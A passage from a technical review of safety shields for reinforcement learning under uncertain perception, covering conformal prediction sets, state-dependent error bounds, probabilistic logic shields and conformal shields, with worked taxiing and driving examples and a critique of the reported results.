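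To guarantee coverage in each state, the designer can compute a separate threshold for each one, using only images of that state. A state enters the prediction set if its score is at most its threshold. With 55 images of a state, the rank for 95 per cent coverage is 54, so the threshold is the second-largest score. For 99 per cent, the rank would be 56, but there are only 55 scores, so the threshold is infinite and the state is in every prediction set.

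A state needs at least 1/δ − 1 images for its threshold to be finite:

| Coverage | Rank of the threshold among all 825 scores | Images needed for each state | Images needed for all 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 785 | 19 | 285 |
| 99% | 818 | 99 | 1,485 |
| 99.5% | 822 | 199 | 2,985 |

Scarbro and colleagues tested these three levels. Their calibration set is large enough for all three on average, but only for 95 per cent in each state. Even the average version relies on very few images at the highest level, where the threshold is the fourth-largest score. With 199 images of a state, the threshold for 99.5 per cent is the largest score, so a single strange image can make the prediction sets much larger.

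Coverage in each state is still an average over different images. For example, the network might classify far-left images correctly in ordinary light and always fail in glare. A pilot facing glare would want to know the coverage for the current image, which is the probability that the prediction set contains the true state given that image.

If the inputs have a continuous distribution, a method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every individual input, with no further assumptions about the data, only by returning a trivial prediction set. For the taxiing aircraft, this set would contain all 15 states regardless of the image. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) states this result, which goes back to Vladimir Vovk.

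The calibration data almost certainly do not contain the exact image the camera has just taken. For any distribution that fits the data, there is another that differs only in assigning a different true state to images extremely close to the new one. No realistic amount of data would be enough to tell the two distributions apart. A method that has to be right under both must therefore also include the other state, and the same argument applies to every state and every image.

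*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines which guarantees are possible between average coverage and coverage for each input. Guarantees remain possible for a limited number of groups that the designer fixes in advance, provided that each group has enough data. The 15 taxiing states are such groups, and "far left in glare" could be another if the designer collected labelled images of it. Stronger guarantees require assumptions about the data. For example, *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* mentions a method that achieves approximate coverage for each input if the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

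### Error bounds that vary with the state

For continuous states, a single error radius must be large enough for the states where the network performs worst, so it is needlessly large everywhere else. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) divides the state space into regions and computes a separate radius for each.

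Waite and colleagues need bounds that hold for an entire run. Because consecutive errors in a run depend on one another, they treat each run as a single data point. A run's score in a region is its largest perception error while the system is in that region. If there are M regions and the permitted probability of a miss is α, each region is allowed a miss probability of α/M. By the union bound, all errors in a new run then stay within the radii of their regions with probability at least 1 − α.

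A run needs this split because it can pass through all M regions, and an excessive error in any one of them breaks the bound. With α = 0.05 and seven regions, each region needs at least 139 runs for a finite radius. A single taxiing image does not need the split because it shows the aircraft in only one state. If coverage is 95 per cent in every state, it is also 95 per cent for the image.

Waite and colleagues use box-shaped regions and search for the best boundaries in two ways. Simulated annealing makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to find a better one later. A genetic algorithm combines and randomly changes the best candidates over many generations. Both favor boundaries that keep the radii small, especially in regions the system visits often. The better version also gives more weight to the early steps of a run because early errors have more time to grow.

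Waite and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. One neural network estimates the car's position from an image, and another controls the car. They used 500 of 4,000 simulated runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the radii and 2,000 for testing. They then ran a reachability analysis, which computes all the positions the car could reach if every perception error stayed within its radius. A smaller range of positions means a less conservative safety analysis.

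With seven regions, the widest range at any step was 0.115, on a track 1.8 units long. An earlier method, whose bounds vary with the time step instead of the state, gave 0.225. The number of regions and their boundaries both made a large difference. Seven equal regions gave 0.203, while five equal regions gave 0.520, much worse than the time-based method. With only two regions, even the best boundaries gave 0.448.

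Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to regions in several dimensions. They also let the search decide how to divide α among the regions, so that a region with a few very large errors can have a larger share and a smaller radius. They added a second case study, a racing car one tenth of normal size that takes a corner using laser distance measurements, and they gave the time-based method more data to tune its bounds. The table compares the versions with the smallest total size of the reachable sets:

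| | State-dependent bounds | Time-dependent bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Mountain Car: greatest width | 0.115 | 0.177 |
| Mountain Car: coverage in test runs | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: guaranteed distance from the wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: coverage in test runs | 97.5% | 94.6% |
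| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the total width is 21 per cent smaller, but the reduction in the greatest width falls from about half in the first paper to about a third against the better-tuned competitor. For the racing car, the total area is only 0.5 per cent smaller, and the guaranteed distance from the wall grows by about a centimetre. The state-dependent bounds held in more test runs than the required 95 per cent. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the union bound, so smaller radii may be possible. Letting the search divide α reduced the racing car's total area only slightly, from 2.498 to 2.456 square metres with nine regions, and did not improve the best total for Mountain Car.

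A shield could also use these radii without knowing which region the system is in. It can check every candidate state and keep those for which the network's estimate lies within the radius for that state's region, just as each taxiing state has its own threshold. However, both papers collect their runs with the same fixed controller they later verify. A reinforcement learning agent changes its policy as it learns, so runs recorded under an earlier policy may no longer be exchangeable with new ones.

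## Weighing actions by their probability of being safe

A shield that assumes perfect perception either allows an action or blocks it, but a perception network returns probabilities. If the network gives "far left" a probability of 3 per cent, the shield needs a way to turn that figure into a decision about the left turn. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) proposed using the probabilities directly. Their shield computes how likely each action is to be safe, then adjusts the agent's policy to make safer actions more likely and riskier ones less likely.

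A probabilistic logic shield requires less knowledge than one computed from a Markov decision process. The designer writes a few rules about what leads to harm, such as "accelerating towards an obstacle usually causes a crash", and does not have to supply the probability of every possible next state.

### The program inside the shield

Yang and colleagues write the shield in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probability. A ProbLog program contains facts, each with a stated probability of being true, and rules that derive other statements from them. For example, the fact "there is an obstacle in front" may have a probability of 0.8.

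Each way of making some facts true and the others false is a possible world. If *F* is the set of true facts and *p<sub>f</sub>* is the probability of fact *f*, the probability of the world is

$$P(w_F) = \prod_{f \in F} p_f \prod_{f \notin F} (1 - p_f)$$

The probability of a statement such as "the car does not crash" is the sum of the probabilities of all worlds in which it follows from the rules. Each world's probability is a product over the facts, which treats them as independent. For mutually exclusive alternatives, such as the five position bands of the taxiing aircraft, ProbLog uses an annotated disjunction, which makes exactly one of them true.

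The shield's program has three parts. An annotated disjunction lists the agent's actions with the probabilities the policy gives them, uncertain facts describe the current state, and rules define what is safe. The rules stay fixed, while the probabilities in the other two parts change with every image.

The policy and perception neural networks return the probabilities of the actions and the facts, respectively. A neural predicate is a logical statement whose probability comes from a neural network. *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (Hinnerichs, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic example, in which a network takes an image of a handwritten digit and gives a probability to each of the ten possible readings. The rules use these probabilities like any others, without processing the pixels.

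From this program, the shield obtains the probability P(safe | *s*, *a*) that action *a* is safe in state *s*. Averaging over the policy π gives the safety of the policy as a whole:

$$P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_{a} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The shield then multiplies each action's probability by its safety and divides by this average, so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

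This is Bayes' rule. The new policy π<sup>+</sup> is the old policy conditional on the action being safe.

### A driving example

AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), an article by Wen-Chi Yang, uses the example of a car approaching a red light with another vehicle on its right. The perception network assigns probability 0.8 to an obstacle in front, 0.2 to one on the left and 0.5 to one on the right. According to the rules, accelerating towards an obstacle in front causes a crash with probability 0.9, and turning towards an obstacle on either side causes a crash with probability 0.4.

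If the car accelerates, it crashes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so accelerating is safe with probability 0.28. Turning left is safe with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, and turning right with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. No rule mentions the other two actions, so they count as safe with probability 1.

| Action | Old policy | Probability of being safe | Product | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
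| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.169 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.140 | 0.236 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.169 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.092 | 0.155 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.270 |

The products add up to 0.592, the safety of the old policy. Dividing each product by this sum gives the last column. The probability of accelerating falls by more than half, and the safety of the policy rises to 0.763.

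The car would still crash in almost a quarter of such situations. Turning right becomes more likely, despite its 20 per cent risk, because it is safer than the old policy was on average. The program also rates doing nothing as perfectly safe, because its rules leave out the case where a moving car does nothing and runs into the obstacle in front.

### Safer by the program's own probabilities

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original one, for every policy and every state. The formula for the new policy gives

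$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s) = \frac{\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}$$

An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the fraction is at least as large as its denominator, which is the old policy's safety. The gain equals the variance of the actions' safety under the old policy, divided by that policy's safety. If all the actions the agent might choose are equally safe, or equally dangerous, the shield changes nothing. The proof also requires the old policy to have some chance of being safe, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

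The paper states the proposition as "always safer", but both sides of the comparison use the program's own probabilities, so it would hold even if the rules were absurd or the network could not detect obstacles. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Debot, Venturato and colleagues credit these shields with strong guarantees about logical constraints. How well such a guarantee protects against actual crashes depends on the quality of the rules and the perception network.

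### Learning through the shield

Many reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy by following its policy gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy network's parameters θ raise the expected reward fastest. The agent tries some actions, and the algorithm makes those that led to high rewards more likely. Yang and colleagues apply this to the shielded policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi^+_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

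Here Ψ<sub>t</sub> is an estimate of the return that followed action *a<sub>t</sub>*, and ∇<sub>θ</sub> is the vector of derivatives with respect to the parameters. The algorithm can compute these derivatives because the shield's calculation consists of sums, products and a division.

However, this gradient also reinforces unsafe actions that earn high reward, and the policy network can learn to cancel the shield's correction. Suppose the car can only accelerate, with a safety of 0.28, or brake, with a safety of 1. If the original policy accelerates 97 per cent of the time, the shielded policy still does so about 90 per cent of the time. By making less safe actions more probable in the original policy, the network can make the shielded policy any mixture of actions that each have a safety above zero.

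Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, −log P<sub>π⁺</sub>(safe | *s*), which is zero for a perfectly safe policy and grows as the policy becomes less safe. The combined gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi^+_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi^+_\theta}(\text{safe} \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The weight α sets how much safety counts relative to reward. The published formula has a minus sign in front of α, but gradient ascent needs a plus sign, because a minus sign would make the policy less safe.

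### How rejecting actions can spoil learning

With a rejecting shield, the agent draws actions from its policy π until the shield accepts one. The accepted actions therefore come from a filtered policy π<sup>+</sup>, but the usual algorithm computes its update as if they came from π. As a result, the agent may learn a poor policy even if the shield is always correct.

Suppose the policy accelerates with probability 0.5, brakes with probability 0.3 and does nothing with probability 0.2, and the shield rejects accelerating. The agent then brakes 60 per cent of the time and does nothing 40 per cent of the time. If both of these actions have a return of −1, neither is better, so the average update should be zero.

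If the policy network computes one score per action and converts the scores to probabilities, the average update to each score is the return times the difference between π<sup>+</sup> and π. The update is −0.3 for braking, −0.2 for doing nothing and +0.5 for accelerating. The algorithm raises the score of the one action that the shield rejects, so the agent proposes it increasingly often. Many algorithms subtract the expected return first, which removes this particular error if the expectation is accurate.

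The example already credits the reward to the action that was carried out, so doing this does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues trace the problem to a general condition. When one policy acts and the algorithm updates another, learning can reliably reach an optimal policy only if the acting policy has some chance of taking each action that the updated policy might take. A shield that rejects actions violates this condition whenever the updated policy might choose an action the shield rejects.

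The gradient through the probabilistic logic shield avoids the mismatch because it updates the same policy that acts. It also includes information about actions the agent did not take, since the program computes the safety of every action. Yang and colleagues prove that their method converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in every state. The proof does not cover noisy perception, and it relies on the policy gradient theorem, which for neural networks generally guarantees only a policy that small changes cannot improve.

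### Three simulated tasks

Yang and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments in three simulated domains. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15 × 15 grid without stepping into fire. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, a car must complete a lap without driving onto the grass. Each domain had an easier and a harder version, and each agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, without a shield, and with a rejecting shield by Hunt and co-authors (2021). The rejecting shield cannot use probabilities, so Yang and colleagues rounded the network's outputs for it, treating a 60 per cent chance of fire as certain fire and a 40 per cent chance as no fire.

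The table shows the violations during learning with noisy sensors, on a scale from 0 to 1 that differs from task to task:

| Task | PPO, no shield | Rejecting shield | Probabilistic logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, easier | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, harder | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, easier | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, harder | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, easier | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
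| Car Racing, harder | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report 24.5 per cent fewer violations with the probabilistic shield than with the rejecting one, and 51.3 per cent fewer than with PPO. These figures are probably percentage points on the scale above, because the table's averages of 0.552 for the rejecting shield and 0.325 for the probabilistic one differ by 23 points, which is a relative reduction of about 41 per cent. They also report a slightly higher return, by 6.5 per cent.

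These results are weaker evidence about uncertain perception than they seem. The reported advantage over the rejecting shield was 25.7 per cent with perfect sensors, slightly more than with noisy ones. Almost three quarters of the advantage in the table comes from Car Racing. The sensors there detect grass but not the car's speed, so the car can slide off the track after an action that looked safe. Even with perfect sensors, the rejecting shield led to more violations in Car Racing than no shield.

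The noisy sensors were also very accurate. They were neural networks trained on 2,000 or 3,000 images and had to exceed 99 per cent accuracy on 100 validation images. If accuracy is counted by image, they made no errors on those 100, which is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.6 per cent. TaxiNet, by comparison, misses almost half of all right turns.

The safety loss made a large difference in some tasks. In the easier version of Stars, training without it gave a return of 0.95 and a violation score of 0.29, whereas setting its weight, α, to 1 gave 0.74 and 0.01. In Pacman, the safety loss hardly reduced violations. Values of α between 0.1 and 1 generally worked best. At α = 5, the car on the harder track had a return of 0.21 and a violation score of 0.77, which was higher than with no shield. Yang and colleagues chose the α with the fewest violations for each task. They used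 the same method to tune a version of the rejecting shield that occasionally accepts any action, and reported an advantage of 13.5 per cent over that version.

### The cost of looking ahead

The basic program evaluates only the next step. To cover more steps, it has to include more facts about the surroundings and describe how they may change. The two-step version for Pacman assumes that the agent moves once and then stands still, and treats every cell a ghost could reach as dangerous.

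Before training, ProbLog compiles the program into a circuit of sums and products, which the shield can reuse for every image. Evaluating a circuit takes time in proportion to its size, but the size can grow exponentially with the program. Yang and colleagues measured the following costs in Pacman:

| Steps of lookahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation | Evaluation | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
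| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 s | 0.01 s | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 s | 0.08 s | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 s | 0.66 s | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 s | 27.39 s | – | – |

The second step brought the largest improvement. Adding a fourth step made the circuit 45 times larger, and Yang and colleagues do not report the return or violations for it. An agent that evaluated this circuit sequentially, once per training step, would need about 190 days for 600,000 training steps.

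The perfect-perception calculation avoids this exponential growth. A designer could combine the two methods for the taxiing aircraft by writing one rule for every state and action, using the risk from that calculation as the rule's probability. The program would then include a five-step lookahead without a larger circuit. But the risk in each rule would assume that the agent knows its exact state from the next step on.

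### When the network's probabilities are wrong

The shield cannot detect when the perception network is badly calibrated. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.02 to an obstacle ahead, but an obstacle is present in 30 per cent of the images to which it assigns that probability. Under the crash rule from the driving example, the shield calculates that accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.02 × 0.9 = 98.2 per cent, when the true probability is 1 − 0.30 × 0.9 = 73 per cent.

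If the other numbers in the example stay the same, the shield now raises the probability of accelerating from 50 to 52 per cent. With the correct figure of 30 per cent, the shield would have lowered that probability to 45 per cent.

The shielded policy can even be less safe than the original. Suppose the car can only accelerate or turn left, the policy chooses each half of the time, and the 92 per cent figure for the safety of turning left is correct. Shielding then lowers the policy's probability of being safe from 82.5 to 82.2 per cent, because the shield slightly favours the less safe action. The proposition still holds because the policy has become safer according to the program's figures.

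A drop of 0.3 percentage points is small, but the safety loss pushes the policy in the same direction throughout training. According to the program's figures, the safest policy is to always accelerate, but this is actually safe only 73 per cent of the time. A larger α makes the problem worse.

Calibrating the network beforehand, for example by temperature scaling, reduces such errors, but the shield does not account for those that remain. It treats a probability of 0.02 the same whether the designer checked it on ten images or ten thousand.

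### Facts that are not independent

Calibrating every fact separately is not enough when a rule combines several facts. Suppose a manoeuvre ends in a crash only if both the lane ahead and the escape lane are blocked, and the network correctly gives each a probability of 20 per cent. ProbLog multiplies the two and gets a risk of 4 per cent. But if a single lorry always blocks both lanes at once, the true risk is 20 per cent.

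Assuming independence can also lead to underestimating the chance of success. If a manoeuvre needs both lanes to be free, the assumption gives a 64 per cent chance of success, but the lorry leaves both lanes free 80 per cent of the time. The driving example avoids the issue because each of its rules mentions only one obstacle.

A designer who knows about the dependence can include it in the program, for instance by making "there is a lorry" a fact and deriving both blocked lanes from it. An annotated disjunction can represent states that exclude each other. Neither method accounts for a dependence that nobody expected, such as glare that hides two obstacles in the same image.

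The basic shield also considers each image separately. An aircraft that was at the far left a moment ago is unlikely to be on the centreline now, but the shield would have to maintain a belief over time to use that information. Yang and colleagues avoid beliefs because updating them requires a model of the environment.

### No hard block

A probabilistic logic shield rules out an action only if the program gives it zero probability of being safe. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is at the far left, pointing straight ahead, and the network assigns this state a probability of 1. Turning left then has a risk of 91 per cent, as computed earlier with a lookahead of five steps. If the original policy chooses all three actions equally often, the shielded policy still turns left 5 per cent of the time, whereas the perfect-perception shield would never allow that turn.

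The shield does even less when the network misreads the aircraft's position. Suppose the aircraft is at the far left but the network gives that band a probability of 3 per cent and the centreline 90 per cent, as in the earlier example of temperature scaling. The shield then lowers the probability of the fatal turn only from 33 to about 32 per cent.

Without a hard block, the agent gets stuck only if every action it might choose has a safety of exactly zero. It can also take small risks to learn, which helped in Car Racing. But the shield doesn't limit the risk of each step, so, unlike an absolute threshold, it doesn't bound the risk over an episode. The designer could add a threshold by setting safety to zero for every action with a risk above 20 per cent. This would block the left turn when the network recognises the position, but the agent could get stuck again, and the threshold would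 still depend on the network's probabilities.

### Facts that come to mean something else

The derivatives that train the policy can also pass through the program into the perception network. Yang and colleagues note this, but in their experiments they trained the sensor networks first and then kept them fixed. This was sensible because the safety loss falls when the policy becomes safer, but also when the network stops detecting obstacles. If the network gave every obstacle a probability of zero, every action would count as perfectly safe and the loss would be zero, even though the road would be no safer.

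Training the network on real outcomes prevents this, because crashes would contradict it. But the network can then predict outcomes correctly while giving the facts the wrong meaning. Researchers who combine neural networks with logic call this a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose a designer trains the taxiing network only on runs in which the aircraft goes straight ahead, each labeled by whether the aircraft left the taxiway. Under the rules, it leaves if it is at the far left and pointing left, or at the far right and pointing right. A network that consistently swaps left and right, in both position and heading, predicts these labels as well as a correct network does, so no amount of this data would reveal the mistake.

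When the aircraft is at the far left, the network mistakenly locates it at the far right, so the shield rates a left turn as the way back to the middle. That turn takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

Outcomes of left and right turns would expose this shortcut, since they differ between the two sides. In general, the designer has to check whether another reading of the facts would explain all the training labels. A more direct remedy is to label some images with the facts themselves, so that the designer can test each neural predicate separately rather than only the program's conclusions.

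### Several agents

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent its own shield. They prove that every agent's policy is then at least as safe as it would be without shielding, as measured by that agent's shield. They stress that this guarantee holds in expectation, so individual steps may still be unsafe. A shield can force a particular action only by rating every other action as certain to be unsafe.

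They also add the safety loss to Q-learning, which learns the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. They prove that this method converges if the safety information is perfect and the values are stored in a table or a linear function, but whether it converges with neural networks remains an open question.

In the experiments, "safe" mostly means "cooperative". In the game Stag-Hunt, two players earn most if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone pays a penalty, and hunting a hare brings a small, certain reward. Unshielded agents learned to hunt hares and earned about 2 per round. With a shield that forbade hunting hares, they earned 5. In a grid version of the game, average episode rewards during training were about 14 without a shield, 68 with a shield that required cooperation only near a stag, and 387 with a stricter shield.

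This shows that well-chosen rules can steer agents towards a better joint outcome, but it does not test how well the shields work when perception is wrong. The proposition also leaves out a danger that separate shields can miss. If two cars approach the same gap, each shield may correctly detect that the gap is empty and rate moving into it as safe, so both cars move in and collide.

### Longer actions

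Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, look further ahead without a larger circuit. Their agent chooses between options, which are fixed ways of acting that last for several steps, such as "drive to the next junction on the left". The safety of an option *o* is the expected product of the safety of its steps:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

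Here T<sub>o</sub> is the number of steps the option lasts. The shield reweights options by this figure just as it reweights single actions.

Computing the expectation exactly would require the transition probabilities, so Ascari and colleagues train a second component, a critic, to estimate the expectation. After each step, they multiply the safety of the action just taken by the critic's estimate for the rest of the option, or by 1 if the option has ended. They then move the critic's previous estimate towards this product. They prove that if every option ends within N steps, the exact version of this calculation reaches the one correct solution in at most N rounds from any initial values.

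They tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city, with ten random seeds. On one map, the agent had to repeat its previous action with probability 0.3, as if it could not brake in time. Compared with a one-step probabilistic logic shield, the option shield reduced violations by 75 per cent when the critic learned alongside the policy, and by 98 per cent when the critic was trained in advance, which requires separate data collection. On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach its goal, while the agent with the option shield learned to reach it.

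Ascari and colleagues assume that the rules are correct and the sensors free of noise. Calibration errors would compound over several steps. If an action appears 98.2 per cent safe but is really 73 per cent safe, a sequence of ten such actions appears 83 per cent safe but is really 4 per cent safe, assuming the steps are independent. More experience would not correct the critic, because it learns from the safety probabilities the program computes rather than from actual crashes.

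## Allowing only actions that are safe in every plausible state

A probabilistic logic shield takes the network's probabilities at face value. The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues uses the probabilities only to decide which states are still plausible. It takes the prediction set for the current image, which conformal prediction computes with the help of held-out labelled images, and allows an action only if the perfect-perception shield allows it in every state of the set. If Δ(*s*) contains the actions allowed in state *s*, and C(*o*) is the prediction set for image *o*, the agent may choose from

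$$\bigcap_{s \in C(o)} \Delta(s)$$

Once a state is in the set, its probability no longer affects which actions are allowed. A far-left position can rule out a left turn whether its probability is 6 or 90 per cent.

The designer does not have to model how the camera and the network produce their errors. The table of allowed actions stays the same, and only the lookup changes. However, 15 states can form 32,767 non-empty prediction sets, and each additional state roughly doubles that number. Scarbro and colleagues therefore suggest computing the allowed actions for a set only when it comes up during operation.

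### Two frames on the taxiway

Suppose the shield's limit is a 20 per cent risk with a lookahead of five steps, as before. The network gives a probability close to 100 per cent that the aircraft points straight ahead, 70 per cent that it is in the left band, and 28 per cent that it is in the far-left band. The prediction set contains both positions.

| Plausible state | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
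|---|---|---|---|
| Left, straight | 18.3% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Far left, straight | 91.0% | 15.9% | 12.6% |
| Highest risk | 91.0% | 15.9% | 12.6% |

The conformal shield allows going straight and turning right. A shield that used only the network's best estimate (the first row) would also allow turning left, even though the aircraft may be at the far left.

The conformal shield prevents this only if the far-left state is in the set. In the earlier temperature example, the set for 95 per cent coverage contained only the centreline and the left band, which both allow all three actions, so the shield would block nothing. At 99 per cent coverage, the set also contained the far-left state, so the shield would block the left turn.

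In a second frame, glare hides the direction of the centreline. The network still places the aircraft in the left band, but all three headings are plausible.

| Plausible state | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, turned left | 91.2% | 23.0% | 9.3% |
| Left, straight | 18.3% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Left, turned right | 8.7% | 11.3% | 90.5% |
| Highest risk | 91.2% | 23.0% | 90.5% |

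Each of the three states has at least one allowed action, but no action is allowed in all three, so the agent has no action it can take. Going straight exceeds the limit by only 3 percentage points and would be allowed if the limit were 30 per cent.

A single state in the prediction set can leave the agent with no permitted action. If the aircraft is at the far left and turned left, for example, even its safest action has a risk of 20.5 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, six of the 15 states have this effect: those in the far-left and far-right bands, whatever the heading. The aircraft therefore stops whenever the network's prediction set includes one of them.

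The designer also has to decide what to do when the prediction set is empty, which can happen when every state's score is above the threshold. Read literally, the formula then allows every action, because the set contains no state to rule one out. The safe choice is to treat an empty set as stuck.

### The guarantee that Scarbro and colleagues want

If the prediction set contains the true state, every action the shield allows is also allowed in the true state. Scarbro and colleagues would therefore like to guarantee, for any allowed action *a* in the true state *s*, that

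$$P\bigl(\sigma(s,a) \le \lambda\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here σ is the risk of the action, λ is the shield's limit and α is the permitted probability that the prediction set misses the true state.

The proof is harder because the calibration images come from a different distribution than the images that the shielded agent sees. In the formal description, the calibration images come from an agent that has no shield and picks its actions at random. In the case study, they come from random positions on the taxiway. A shielded agent goes to different places because of the prediction sets that the calibration produced. If the network performs worse there, this policy-induced shift can push the coverage below 95 per cent.

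Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shielded agent and repeating the calibration, but they leave to future work whether this leads to the guarantee. Setting a separate threshold for each state would remove much of the problem, since coverage would depend far less on how often the agent visits each state. However, the calibration set is large enough for separate thresholds only at 95 per cent coverage.

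Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) aim at this gap directly in *Perceive With Confidence*. They calibrate large pre-trained networks that detect objects for a robot. Their procedure, also based on conformal prediction, is meant to stay valid when the robot's decisions change the states from which it sees its surroundings. They describe the work as the first to give such assurances for perception and planning together in new environments. However, it concerns using a safe planner to avoid collisions and does not supply the missing proof for the taxiing shield.

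Scarbro and colleagues also give no guarantee for the whole episode, because their existing bound assumes perfect perception. Even if the one-step guarantee held at 99.5 per cent coverage, the chance of at least one miss in 30 steps could be as high as 15 per cent (30 × 0.5), on top of the risk that λ already permits.

### Failure, stuck and success in the taxiing study

The conformal shield has no proof, so the evidence for it comes from the taxiing case study. Scarbro and colleagues tested coverage levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent and risk limits of 30, 20 and 10 per cent, for runs of 1 to 30 steps. Every run started with the aircraft on the centreline, pointing straight ahead.

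Scarbro and colleagues counted how often the network returned each prediction set for each true state in the test images, and used these frequencies in place of the camera and the network. They then used a model checker, a program that computes probabilities over all possible runs, to find the probability of failing, getting stuck or completing the run, rather than estimating it from simulated runs. They did this for an agent that picks the worst allowed action, one that picks at random, and one that picks the action with the lowest worst-case risk across the prediction set.

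The probabilities of failing and of getting stuck both rose with the length of the run. Changing the settings had the following effects:

| Change | Failure | Stuck | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher coverage | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Stricter risk limit, 95% coverage | Lower | Slightly higher | Not reported separately |
| Stricter risk limit, higher coverage | Lower | Much higher | Lower |

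The conformal shield generally led to fewer failures than a shield that relies on the network's single best estimate. At 95 per cent coverage it also completed more runs, because it seldom got stuck, but at 99 and 99.5 per cent it completed fewer than the simpler shield.

Only the result at 95 per cent clearly favours the conformal shield. Scarbro and colleagues attribute the lower failure rate at the higher levels to the agent getting stuck so often. A run that stops early has fewer steps in which to fail, and a shield that stopped every aircraft at the start would have no failures. A fairer comparison would include what happens after the stop. Scarbro and colleagues mention options such as taking another picture or going straight, but do not model any.

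The two shields may also have differed in their risk limits. Scarbro and colleagues report that the simpler shield had at least one allowed action in every state, so it could never get stuck. Given the risks in the taxiing model, this is true with a limit of 30 per cent but not with 20 or 10. The simpler shield was therefore probably built with the 30 per cent limit. If so, some of the advantage of the conformal shields with stricter limits comes from those limits and not from the prediction sets.

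The test set is also as small as the calibration set, so it may contain no example of a rare error. The model checker would then treat that error as impossible.

### Misses among the allowed actions

Suppose that the coverage really is 95 per cent for the images the shielded agent sees. In 1,000 frames, the prediction set then misses the true state about 50 times. Suppose also that the shield allows a risky action, such as a left turn, in 200 of these frames. All 50 misses could be among the 200, so up to 25 per cent of the frames in which the agent may turn left could be misses. In general,

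$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{action allowed}) \le \frac{\alpha}{P(\text{action allowed})}$$

The true share may be much lower than this bound. Not every miss is dangerous either, because the missing state may allow the same action. But there is reason to expect more misses among the allowed cases than elsewhere. The shield blocks a left turn when "far left" is in the prediction set, so omitting that state can make the turn available. If the aircraft is at the far left and pointing straight ahead, every frame in which the shield allows the left turn is a miss.

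Misses also tend to occur together. Geng and colleagues note that camera images may blur at high speed and that laser beams may reflect badly when the sensor faces its surroundings at certain angles.

Getting stuck similarly raises the miss rate in the frames where the aircraft moves, because large prediction sets leave the agent stuck more often and are also less likely to miss the true state. If the agent is stuck in 400 of the 1,000 frames and all 50 misses are in the other 600, the miss rate is 5 per cent overall but 8.3 per cent in the frames where the aircraft moves.

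A reinforcement learning agent may make the problem worse. If left turns bring more reward, for example because they shorten the route, the agent learns to turn left whenever the shield allows it, including when the shield allows the turn only because of a missed detection.

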